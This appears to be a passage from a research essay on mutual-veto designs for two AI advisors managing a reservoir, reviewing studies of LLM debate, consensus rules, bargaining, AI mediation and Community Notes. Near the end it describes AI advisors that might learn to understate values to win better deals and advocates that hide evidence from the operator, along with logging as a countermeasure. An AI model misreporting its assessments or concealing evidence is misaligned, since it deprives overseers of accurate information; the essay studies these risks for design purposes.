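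These numbers overstate how often agents give way, because they include debates in which the agents went on disagreeing. The comparison also favours groups of three, because two of the three agents may be right at the start, while at most one can be right when a pair disagrees. Still, the pairs gained almost nothing from talking. The best pair scored 66.6% on the exam, and the better model alone scored 66.5%. Groups did best when they combined an agent told to keep the peace with one told to dissent.

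Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature consensus, meaning that the agents agreed before they had checked the answer properly, appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The problems with consensus often began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. These results suggest that the agents' first mistakes matter less than whether anyone corrects them, but they don't prove that early agreement caused the failures, since a hard question could lead to both.

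Agents that were right often lost to a majority. On questions about ethics, a correct minority changed the group's answer in 1.9% of debates and failed to change it in 28.8%. A pair has no majority, so the pressure on each advisor may be weaker. Pitre and colleagues also found debates in which the group's answer kept changing. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) similarly notes that a majority in one round may not last, because the agents can keep revising their answers. A system with vetoes therefore needs to finalize the text of a proposal before collecting votes.

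An advisor that makes concessions gives way only if it accepts something worse than the default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 216 people in trading games. The models made cautious, conceding offers that other models usually accepted, while people's offers were rejected more often. The two groups gained about the same amount overall. A supply advisor that accepts 72% when it could have held out for 79% has made a poor bargain, but it is still better off than at 90%.

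### Does a stricter rule change the result?

If agents agree this readily, a unanimity rule might rarely block a decision. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven decision rules on groups of three agents and kept everything else the same. Under the three consensus rules, the agents revised a shared answer until a majority, a supermajority or all of them accepted it. Under the four voting rules, they chose among several answers.

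With the smaller of two Llama 3 models, requiring all three agents to agree, instead of a majority, changed the score by no more than 2.3 points on any of six tests, which is within the variation between runs. Groups using consensus rules needed 1.42 rounds on average, so the third agent rarely held out for long, and the bias toward inaction that the screening model predicts had little chance to appear. Kaesberg and colleagues contrast this with 3.38 rounds for voting, but their voters had to talk for three rounds before the first ballot.

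Agreeable agents can cause a deadlock. Under approval voting, where each agent could endorse any number of answers, 59% of the discussions ended without a decision because the agents often endorsed every answer, which produced ties.

The choice between consensus and voting mattered more than the threshold. In a reading test, some passages did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. Consensus did better than voting on those questions, and stricter consensus did better still. Voting did better when the passage contained the answer, and it scored higher overall, with 56.7 points to 43.6. This resembles the trade-off in the screening model, where a second veto stops bad actions but also blocks good ones. The parallel is loose, because the agents had to agree that a question was unanswerable, whereas a default takes effect without agreement. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent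 Large Language Model Conversations* reports a similar pattern, with consensus doing better on knowledge tasks and voting on logic tasks. It is Kaesberg's master's thesis from the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, compared voting and consensus on a legal task. Three agents judged whether Japanese statutes supported a claim:

| Model | One agent alone | Three agents, voting | Three agents, consensus |
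|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

The results only partly support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that forced consensus helps larger models, which can correct each other, and hurts smaller ones, which agree too easily. Consensus did better than voting with both larger models and worse with both smaller ones. But Qwen3-8B still did better with consensus than alone, and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from any debate. Only the Llama model clearly did worse when it had to agree. The test sets had between 73 and 109 questions, so a gap of two points means little.

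The consensus rule in this experiment also dropped from unanimity to two thirds once the discussion reached its time limit. A lone agent who held out to the end was therefore outvoted, whereas an advisor with a real veto would have blocked the decision.

Longer discussion slightly lowered accuracy in both studies, whereas in DPBench it removed the deadlocks. The tasks probably explain the difference. Discussion helps agents coordinate their moves by letting them hear each other's plans, but it can make them less independent when they are supposed to catch each other's errors.

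### Agents with conflicting goals

Few experiments give language models conflicting goals and set a default outcome that applies if they fail to agree. The three closest examples date from October and November 2026. None pairs two advisors with opposed priorities, and only one tests what its researchers call a frontier model.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 agents in a network had to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half earned £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the amounts were reversed for the other half. If the group had not agreed after 50 rounds, no agent earned anything. Six open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), but ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 (71.7%). People in comparable experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time.

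Agents made agreement less likely when they kept their preferred colour after most of their neighbours had chosen the other. In one set of 30 games, the agents running Qwen 2.5 72B never gave up their preferred colour, so they earned nothing when they could have had £0.15. Giving way was the right choice here, since everyone earned more from either colour than from the default. The reservoir at 90% is similar, because both advisors would gain from 72% or 79% and disagree only about which to choose. At 60%, the same willingness to give way would be a fault. The network also made agreement harder than it would be for a pair. When the agents sat in nine tight clusters and could not send messages, even those running ChatGPT 5.6-sol never reached agreement.

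Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, measured both failures in the same games. Five parties negotiated a project with five issues and four options for each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores and a minimum score, which it received if the talks failed. A deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds, but one party secretly wanted no deal. If that party voted no, the other four had to be unanimous. At least one deal in every game met the minimums of all four.

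In the table below, a deal is sound if no party accepted less than its minimum. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals that were not sound | Games that ended in a sound deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 67% | 46% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 95% | 1% | 94% |
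| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 96% | 15% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 100% | 68% | 32% |

The model that agreed most often produced the fewest sound deals. Some of its bad votes may have come from poor arithmetic rather than a tendency to agree. Each party had to add up five scores and compare the total with its minimum, and models did this much better when they could reason first. Whatever the cause, a party could end up with a deal below its minimum. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided both failures, at least in this game.

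Gemini and Grok stalled mainly because some agents held out for more. Two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard, and with these models they rejected 72% and 81% of the proposals that met their own minimums. One agent wrote in its notes in round 8 of 15 that it was "way too early to settle". Another expected two other parties to reject a deal and reasoned that its own vote made no difference. One of those two accepted, but the deal still failed. A strategic voter in the jury models would have considered what its vote would do if the others accepted.

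In Ali's bargaining games, the voters behaved well and the proposer caused the trouble. In one game, a failed vote would leave the three groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, which represented the first group, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, so all three groups got the fallback points. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which was better for its own group than the requested plan.

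That game was one of 60 that Ali ran twice, using Qwen3-Next-80B. Both versions reminded the proposer that it needed all three votes, but only one showed how many groups would gain from each plan. Showing that count raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31. This is still unimpressive, because a proposer choosing at random would have offered a plan that benefited everyone half the time. The model may also have just picked a plan marked "3" without learning anything about bargaining. But the result shows that voters can reject offers even when a plan they would all accept is available, and that better proposals can lead to agreement without making any voter more lenient.

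### Why the two failures need opposite remedies

A designer who sees many timeouts will want to tell the advisors to compromise. This is good advice when the target is 90% and one advisor is holding out for 72% and the other for 79%. When the target is 60%, the advisors can compromise only if one of them approves a change that is worse by its own priority. The supply advisor might approve 50%, and the log would then contain two approvals for a change that only the flood advisor's priority supports.

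This is worse than having one advisor, because the operator believes there are two independent checks. In the earlier screening example, a single advisor passed 20% of bad actions and two independent ones passed 4%. If the second advisor always ends up agreeing with the first, 20% pass, while the operator still expects 4%. A stall at least leaves the vetoes intact, although it can be just as harmful if the default is dangerous.

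The models in the games that Sarker and colleagues ran would need contradictory instructions. The hard bargainers running on Gemini needed to accept good deals sooner, while GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning needed to refuse more deals. Giving either instruction to the wrong model would make its failure worse. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) likewise finds that the parties' bargaining style matters more than the length of the talks. Simulated parties with a compromising or collaborative style settled much more often than competitive ones, while extra turns helped only slightly. The paper also found signs of superficial agreement, so a high settlement rate does not prove that the settlements were good.

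An operator can tell whether advisors have stalled or given way by asking each one privately, before any discussion, to score the default and a range of alternatives. If the talks time out even though both advisors scored the same alternative above the default, they have stalled, and more rounds or better proposals may help. If an advisor approves an alternative it had scored below the default, and nobody has presented new evidence, it has given way. It then needs a firmer instruction to protect its priority, or a final vote in which it sees the proposal and the default but not the other advisor's arguments.

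## When does a veto on both sides produce a better proposal?

Under a mutual veto, a proposal passes only if both advisors like it, so the proposer has a reason to look harder for one they both like. The best result is a synthesis, a new proposal that each advisor prefers to the default and that neither would have made alone. If vetoes reliably led to syntheses, the bias toward inaction would matter much less.

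### A package deal

Suppose the target is 60% and the operator is considering two changes. Each advisor scores them on its own scale. Raising the target to 70% would lower the flood advisor's score by 10 points and raise the supply advisor's by 10. Building a new embankment beside the town would raise the flood advisor's score by 16 points. It would lower the supply advisor's by 4, because the reservoir would have to stay low during construction.

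| Proposal | Flood advisor | Supply advisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 70% | −10 | +10 | Flood advisor blocks |
| Embankment | +16 | −4 | Supply advisor blocks |
| Both together | +6 | +6 | Passes |

All of the gain comes from the embankment, which gives the flood advisor many more points than it takes from the supply advisor. Raising the target only moves points from the flood advisor to the supply advisor, so it can compensate the supply advisor for the embankment. Both would accept any transfer between 4 and 16 points, so a proposal that includes the embankment would pass with any target between 64% and 76%. The flood advisor would propose just over 64% and the supply advisor just under 76%.

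The deal needs more than one issue, because the advisors have nothing to trade between their two ideals if only the water level is negotiable. The advisors must also give the issues different priorities. If the embankment were worth only 4 points to the flood advisor, any rise in the target large enough to compensate the supply advisor would cancel the flood advisor's gain. Somebody must have the power to put both changes into one proposal. The proposer also needs a fair idea of what the other side values, or it may ask for too much, as the flood advisor did earlier when it misjudged the supply advisor's ideal.

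### Agreements that only look like synthesis

The usual alternative is to split the difference on each issue. A half-height embankment with a 65% target would pass, but if costs and benefits shrink in proportion, it would give each advisor only about 3 points, half what the full package gives. The earlier deal on a 60% target and a refill on day 45 also split the difference, but no other deal would have been better for both advisors, because both gave the two issues equal weight. When the weights differ, compromising on every issue gives up the gains both advisors could get if each conceded more on the issue it weights less.

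Another way to get two approvals is to drop everything contested. The advisors might agree to replace an old gauge that both rely on, for a gain of 1 point each. This proposal does no harm, but it leaves the target and the town's flood risk unchanged, and an operator who counts approvals will record it as a success.

Vague wording is worse, because the advisors can agree to the same text while expecting different outcomes. Suppose the proposal is to hold the reservoir "at a prudent level", which the flood advisor reads as 45% and the supply advisor as 75%. Each expects to end up 15 points closer to its ideal, so both score the sentence well above the real package. But no single level can satisfy both readings, and whoever operates the gates will decide which advisor was wrong. The scoring rubric in *Agora* (2026), a system that teaches people to find consensus, includes a similar warning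 that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may win high support and still deserve a low mark for quality. The operator can catch this problem by asking each advisor separately what water level it expects the text to produce.

### Why good deals fail when values are private

Suppose a mediator asks both advisors for their scores and picks the target that gives them equal gains. If both answer honestly, it picks 70% and each gains 6 points. If the flood advisor understates the embankment's value to it as 12 points, the mediator picks 68%, and the flood advisor actually gains 8 while the supply advisor gains 4. The supply advisor has the same incentive to misreport. If it also claims that it would lose 13 points from the embankment, the mediator compares a benefit of 12 with a loss of 13 and reports that no deal exists, so both advisors miss out on their 6 points.

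In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object, when either value might be the higher one. They proved that no bargaining procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen while both sides take part willingly, have no reason to lie, and receive no money from outside.

One way to encourage honest reports is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But if the buyer's value is 14 and the seller's is 8, the buyer pays 8, the seller receives 14, and somebody else has to supply the remaining 6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that makes all the worthwhile trades must run a deficit on average.

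The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20, the best procedure without a subsidy makes the trade only when the buyer's value is at least 5 higher than the seller's. That misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those have the smallest gains, so it loses only about 16% of the total gain. The theorem also doesn't apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the flood advisor were certain to gain at least 12 from the embankment and the supply advisor were certain to lose at most 8, a fixed 10-point rise would suit both, and neither would need to reveal its exact value.

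George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the problem gets far worse with many parties. Suppose an embankment costs 4 units per household, and households value it at anywhere from 0 to 10. In a large town the average value is almost certainly close to 5, so the embankment is worth building. But if nobody has to pay more than they say it is worth to them, each household does best to claim very little, since its own answer hardly affects whether the embankment is built. As the town grows, the chance of building it falls toward zero under any voluntary procedure.

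Two advisors avoid that version of holdout, because either one's refusal ends the deal. Each can still hold out for a larger share of the gain.

### Experiments with unanimity and majority rule

*Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988) tested whether a unanimity rule leads people toward better deals. Small groups negotiated under unanimity or majority rule, with or without an agenda, and with higher or lower aspirations. Groups under unanimity combined their members' interests better and achieved more as a group. Following an explicit agenda did not lower group profit, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

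The agenda did matter in their next experiment. *Negotiation in small groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989) compared groups that took the issues one at a time with groups that negotiated them as a package. Groups that went issue by issue were less likely to find mutually beneficial agreements, and those that also used majority rule did significantly worse than groups with any other combination of agenda and decision rule. Unanimity seems to have offset some of the harm of the issue-by-issue agenda, perhaps because members who could not be outvoted on one issue still had something to trade on the next.

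These results are encouraging for vetoes, but they apply only partly to two advisors. Under majority rule, two members of a group of three can make an easy deal and leave out the third. A veto prevents this. A pair has no third member to leave out, so the fair comparison for the reservoir is with one advisor deciding alone, which these experiments did not test.

The effect of a veto also depends on the members' motives. In *Integrative and distributive negotiation in small groups* (2002), Beersma and De Dreu varied both motives and the decision rule in three-person groups, some of which contained two members with compatible interests. In a later experiment with 97 groups of three, *Majority and Minority Influence in Group Negotiation* (2007), they and a colleague found that under unanimity the minority member blocked decisions and harmed the group only when that member had selfish motives.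 Under majority rule, the danger was that the other two would join forces at the minority's expense.

*Are individualistic orientations collectively valuable* (2008) reports nearly the opposite result, which matters here because an AI advisor with a single priority is self-interested by design. In a three-person negotiation with 228 students, entirely self-interested groups reached higher joint gains than any other mixture and did more to combine their interests toward the end. The members knew each other's motives, which may have helped. Cooperative groups were more satisfied but missed more of the possible joint gains. The two experiments are hard to reconcile fully, but together they suggest that negotiators can pursue their own priorities and still reach a good package, while one who gives in early may never discover the trade.

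Delay is a clearer drawback of unanimity. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, with the sum shrinking by 10% after every failed round. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap exists because unanimity needs one more vote, but individuals also became tougher. When offered about 30% of the money, which theory predicts is just enough for them to accept, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. People in the venture-capital experiments became more lenient when they held a veto, but they all shared the same score.

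Rejecting offers gained people little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow, people who rejected an average offer of 28% were offered 32% in the next round, but the sum had shrunk, so the offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76. However, nearly every proposal under unanimity gave all three members at least 30%, while under majority rule 78% of the later proposals gave one member nothing.

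Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity added delay in both small and large groups, but no more in large ones, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that holdout gets especially bad as a group that needs unanimity grows. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports that groups under unanimity also talked longer before anyone made a proposal, even though every second increased the chance that the game would end without one.

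All three bargaining experiments had a fixed sum to divide, so no proposal could be better for everyone than another. They measure how much time a veto adds, but not the benefit that Thompson and colleagues found when the parties had interests they could combine.

### Machines that draft the agreement

The negotiators in these experiments had to find the deal themselves, but a mediator that sees both sides' views could draft one for them. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a group, usually of five people, wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each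 member would rank them. The system used those predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. Members then ranked the best drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, so the result doesn't show how the machine compares with professionals. In one set of sessions, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

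It is unclear whether the group statements were syntheses or compromises. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line from agreement to disagreement with the question, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. This is consistent with compromise, but the measure could not have detected a package deal. The reservoir deal would also look like a compromise on this line, because its 70% target lies between the two ideals and the embankment would not appear. A more important difference from the reservoir case is that members gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, since it had no practical effect on them.

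The machine also gave nobody a veto. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that its voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. They propose a different test of common ground, the proportional veto core, which lets a group with 30% of the voters rule out a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. With two voters, each can rule out any alternative that it ranks below more than half of the others. If the alternatives are all water levels from 0 to 100%, the flood advisor rules out everything above 65% and the supply advisor everything below 50%, leaving 50% to 65%. Some alternative always survives, because the test gives the status quo no special protection. This also means an advisor can end up worse off than under the status quo, as the supply advisor would at every surviving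 level if the current target were 79%.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's researchers later warned that a system that optimises for endorsement in very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", although the small groups got informative ones. *Habermolt* (2026) extends AI mediation by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since people have limited time to read and write. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that making consensus the goal may conflict with deliberation itself.

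Hale and Gratch (2026) study something closer to a package deal in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people played the seller of a basketball jersey in a dispute with an AI buyer. The two sides argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies, and either could walk away. The buyer cared most about the refund. Sellers also cared about it, but many cared nearly as much about getting the bad review removed, so the two sides often had something to trade.

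Human and AI mediators could both see each side's priorities, but the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities and the humans at 7%. Knowing the priorities evidently doesn't ensure that a mediator will use them. Disputes with an AI mediator appeared to produce higher joint gains where the priorities differed most, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The suggestions did not clearly prevent deadlock. Sellers and buyers failed to agree in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

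### Community Notes

The largest working system that requires agreement across a divide is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. Until February 2022, a note appeared if a large enough majority rated it helpful. X then switched to an algorithm that requires approval from raters who usually disagree. A note that only one side finds helpful stays hidden, but this is not strictly a mutual veto because no single rater can block a note.

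As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets it out, the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product captures support that comes from sharing a viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness. A note appears only if its iₙ is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks. Suppose the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1, with the averages and corrections left out. A note that both sides rate 1 has a helpfulness of 1 and no slant. A note that one side rates 1 and the other rates 0 has a helpfulness of 0.5, which is high enough, but its slant of 0.5 keeps it hidden.

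Only about one in ten notes appears on X, and 6% on Meta's version of the system, according to Laprevotte. Notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, whereas posts on X collect half of their reposts within about six hours, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Some slow cases pull the average up. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that half of the successful notes reached helpful status within 6.2 hours of being written, while the average was 21.7 hours. A note can also disappear if later ratings go against it, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

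Most hidden notes have no clear verdict against them, so the veto alone does not explain why they are hidden. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 87.7% of notes stayed in the category "Needs More Ratings" over the system's first four years. The algorithm treats each note as if it started with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with nine real ratings needs an average rating of about 0.80, adjusted for the raters, to pass the helpfulness threshold, while one with 90 needs 0.44. Some 530,000 hidden notes failed only that threshold, and a third of these had ratings that were good enough but too few. Many never got enough because eligible raters stopped looking after the first day. Two AI advisors that vote on every proposal would not have this shortage of ratings.

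The notes that X's Community Notes system publishes are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But the system also hides good notes. Laprevotte tested an alternative rule on 857,256 past notes, and it selected 35,945 that X had not published. Raters from the general population judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. The alternative also missed about a quarter of the notes X had published, so the test is stronger evidence that X's rule omits good notes than that the alternative is better.

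Bertani and colleagues compared notes from before and after the 2022 switch to see whether the need for agreement changes what people write. Both the notes and the contributors became less sharply divided into two camps. This happened gradually over several months, as one would expect if people were learning to write for both sides. Contributors also rated each other more harshly, but less along party lines. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher, with an average of 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). X was also changing in other ways during those months. The notes probably became less partisan, but it is still unclear whether they became better.

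More and better proposals have had a clearer effect. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that AI writers have raised the number of helpful notes per day by 86%. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes while using only 22% of the ratings. The approval rule had not become easier for the AI's notes to satisfy.

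Revising a draft in response to objections has worked less well so far. X's Collaborative Notes start as AI drafts, which the system rewrites as raters send suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions and found that feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. Yet these notes appeared less often than notes by people or AI alone. They mostly covered posts that attracted no other notes, and too few people rated them.

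### What two AI advisors could manage

Two AI advisors could meet some of the conditions for a package deal more easily than people can. The operator decides whether proposals may combine several issues, and a third model could do the drafting. If each advisor scores 30 possible measures, from embankments to pipe repairs, a program can check all 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three in seconds for combinations that leave both advisors better off. The advisors should then score the most promising packages as a whole, because the parts can interact. For example, a higher water level is less dangerous once an embankment protects the town, so a package with both may be better for the flood advisor than the separate scores suggest.

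Software has its greatest advantage in learning the other side's values. The buyer in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model can keep a value secret, but the operator can test the advisors on hypothetical packages, just as it can on hypothetical targets. The advantage depends on how the designers trained the advisors. If they rewarded the flood advisor for the flood safety it won in final deals, understating the embankment's value would increase its reward, and it might learn to do so. Rewarding it for accurate scores instead, and locking in those scores before any bargaining starts, would remove most of that incentive.

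Unequal priorities are harder to arrange, because changing the procedure can't create them. The embankment deal works because a low-lying town happens to gain a lot from a structure that requires giving up little water. The operator can search for more such measures, and a language model may suggest some that nobody had listed. If every available measure hurts one advisor as much as it helps the other, even a perfect mediator with full access to both sets of scores will leave the target at 60%.

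## Which rules keep a veto's protection and lose fewer good actions?

An operator who can't accept a target stuck at 60% has to change the rule itself. The operator can compare replacements by how many good actions they lose, how many bad ones they let through, and how much they let others harm a priority when that priority's advisor objects.

In the earlier example of 100 good proposals, fallible advisors passed about 35, and perfect ones would pass only the 40 that served both priorities. Better voting can therefore recover only about five good actions. A rule that passes many of the 60 contested proposals must either compensate the advisor that loses or override it.

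### A ballot with a mild no

Under unanimity, an advisor with slightly unfavourable evidence must either approve, which hides the evidence, or block the action. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) analyses a rule with a third option. Each voter chooses yes, no or veto, and the action goes ahead if a majority says yes and nobody vetoes.

They prove that with three or more voters, this rule is at least as good as unanimity or simple majority at making changes that benefit everyone and rejecting the rest. A voter who would dislike the change whatever the facts always vetoes it. The other voters' choices matter only when no such voter is present, so they can vote as if everyone shared their goal. They can also cast any combination of votes that unanimity or simple majority allows. When voters share a goal, none gains by departing from the combination that works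 best for the group, so having more options on the ballot can't make their best result worse.

When five advisors share a goal and each has evidence that is 80% accurate, strategic voting under unanimity passes 63% of good actions and 11% of bad ones. If they can also vote no without vetoing, each can vote according to its evidence, and the figures become 94% and 6%, the same as under simple majority. Unlike simple majority, this rule still lets a member who stands to lose block the action. Bouton and colleagues also show that no voter, even a committed opponent of change, should expect to do worse under this rule than under unanimity.

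In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), the same economists compared unanimity with majority rule with a veto, using students in groups of nine. A computer picked a blue or a red jar, and each student saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The group earned more if it named the right jar, and red was the default. Groups were wrong 38.3% of the time under unanimity and 12.7% of the time under majority rule with a veto. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer omission errors. When five of the nine balls were blue, for example, unanimity led to the right answer only about 4% of the time.

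The advantage disappeared when a single red ball was close to proof. The error rate was then 10.0% under unanimity, 13.3% under the veto rule and 29.3% under simple majority. The difference between unanimity and the veto rule was not statistically significant. A flood model that sometimes has decisive evidence of danger therefore needs a veto, but gains little from a milder option.

When the experimenters called the mild no "abstain" and the veto "red", mistakes rose from 12.7% to 36.3%, although the rule was mathematically the same. Among students who saw a red ball, the share who vetoed rose from 2% to 28%. Language models can also be sensitive to wording, so an operator should test the labels before relying on them.

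The European Union has a version of this rule, called constructive abstention, for foreign policy. As Bouton explains in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*, a government that formally abstains need not apply the decision but must accept that it commits the Union. The decision fails if more than a third of the governments abstain this way. In most other unanimous EU votes, abstaining counts as consent.

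With only two voters, a majority requires both, so a plain no blocks an action just as a veto does. Majority rule with a veto works better inside each advisor. Suppose each advisor is three models instead of one, each model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of each trio is then right about 90% of the time. If both trios must approve, about 32 of the 40 shared proposals pass, up from about 26, and fewer contested ones pass by mistake. A single flood model can still veto an action if it alone detects a cracked gate. Language models share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller. It would also be smaller if the models could honestly pool their evidence before voting, because unanimity works well in that case too.

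None of this helps with the 60 contested proposals, because the advisor that stands to lose still vetoes them.

### Opposed advocates and a judge

A more drastic change takes the decision away from the advisors. They argue for opposite sides, and the operator, or another model, decides.

Opposed advocates may gather more evidence than one neutral adviser, as Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains their argument. Suppose the operator can lower the target, raise it or leave it alone, and can reward an adviser only according to that decision. A single adviser who has found a reason to lower the target has little incentive to look for reasons to raise it, because the two would cancel out and the operator would leave the target alone, as if the adviser had found nothing. Rewarding the adviser for no change wouldn't help,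 since an adviser who did no research would earn the same reward.

Two advocates avoid this problem. If each advocate's search costs 1 unit and finds evidence 40% of the time, the flood advocate finds evidence when the supply advocate doesn't, and so wins, 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of about 4.2 units for a lower target is enough to make its search worthwhile, and the supply advocate needs the same reward for a higher target. AI models would receive these rewards during training.

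If the flood advocate finds evidence early, the supply advocate can at best keep the target where it is, and it stops looking unless it is rewarded for doing so. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search one after the other lowers the rewards they need, but either takes longer or gathers less evidence. When the reservoir is rising, there may not be time to search this way.

Advocates can also hide what they find. Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study advisers who share the decision-maker's goals but hold different beliefs. The further an adviser's opinion is from the decision-maker's, the harder the adviser works to gather information and the less of it they reveal. The decision-maker is still better off with an adviser who disagrees somewhat than with one who fully agrees. An operator can make hiding information harder by logging every forecast and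 document that each model retrieves.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A model of expertise* (2001) that consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Experts with opposite biases may reveal everything they know if they can also rebut each other. So two flood models with the same bias would be a poor substitute for a flood model and a supply model.

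Experiments with AI debaters give this idea some support. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Hearing two opposed debaters raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. About half of the people who began with the right answer and then heard only the case against it changed to the wrong one.

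Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same. When the researchers combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%.

AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4, another older model, fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Panels of three AI judges also did worse when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. An operator with several judges should therefore count their votes separately instead of making them agree.

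On code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked its claims. One critique gave most of the benefit, and rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, although they are important in Krishna and Morgan's theory. If one language model argues both sides, the side it already favours may get the better argument, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending what they believed.

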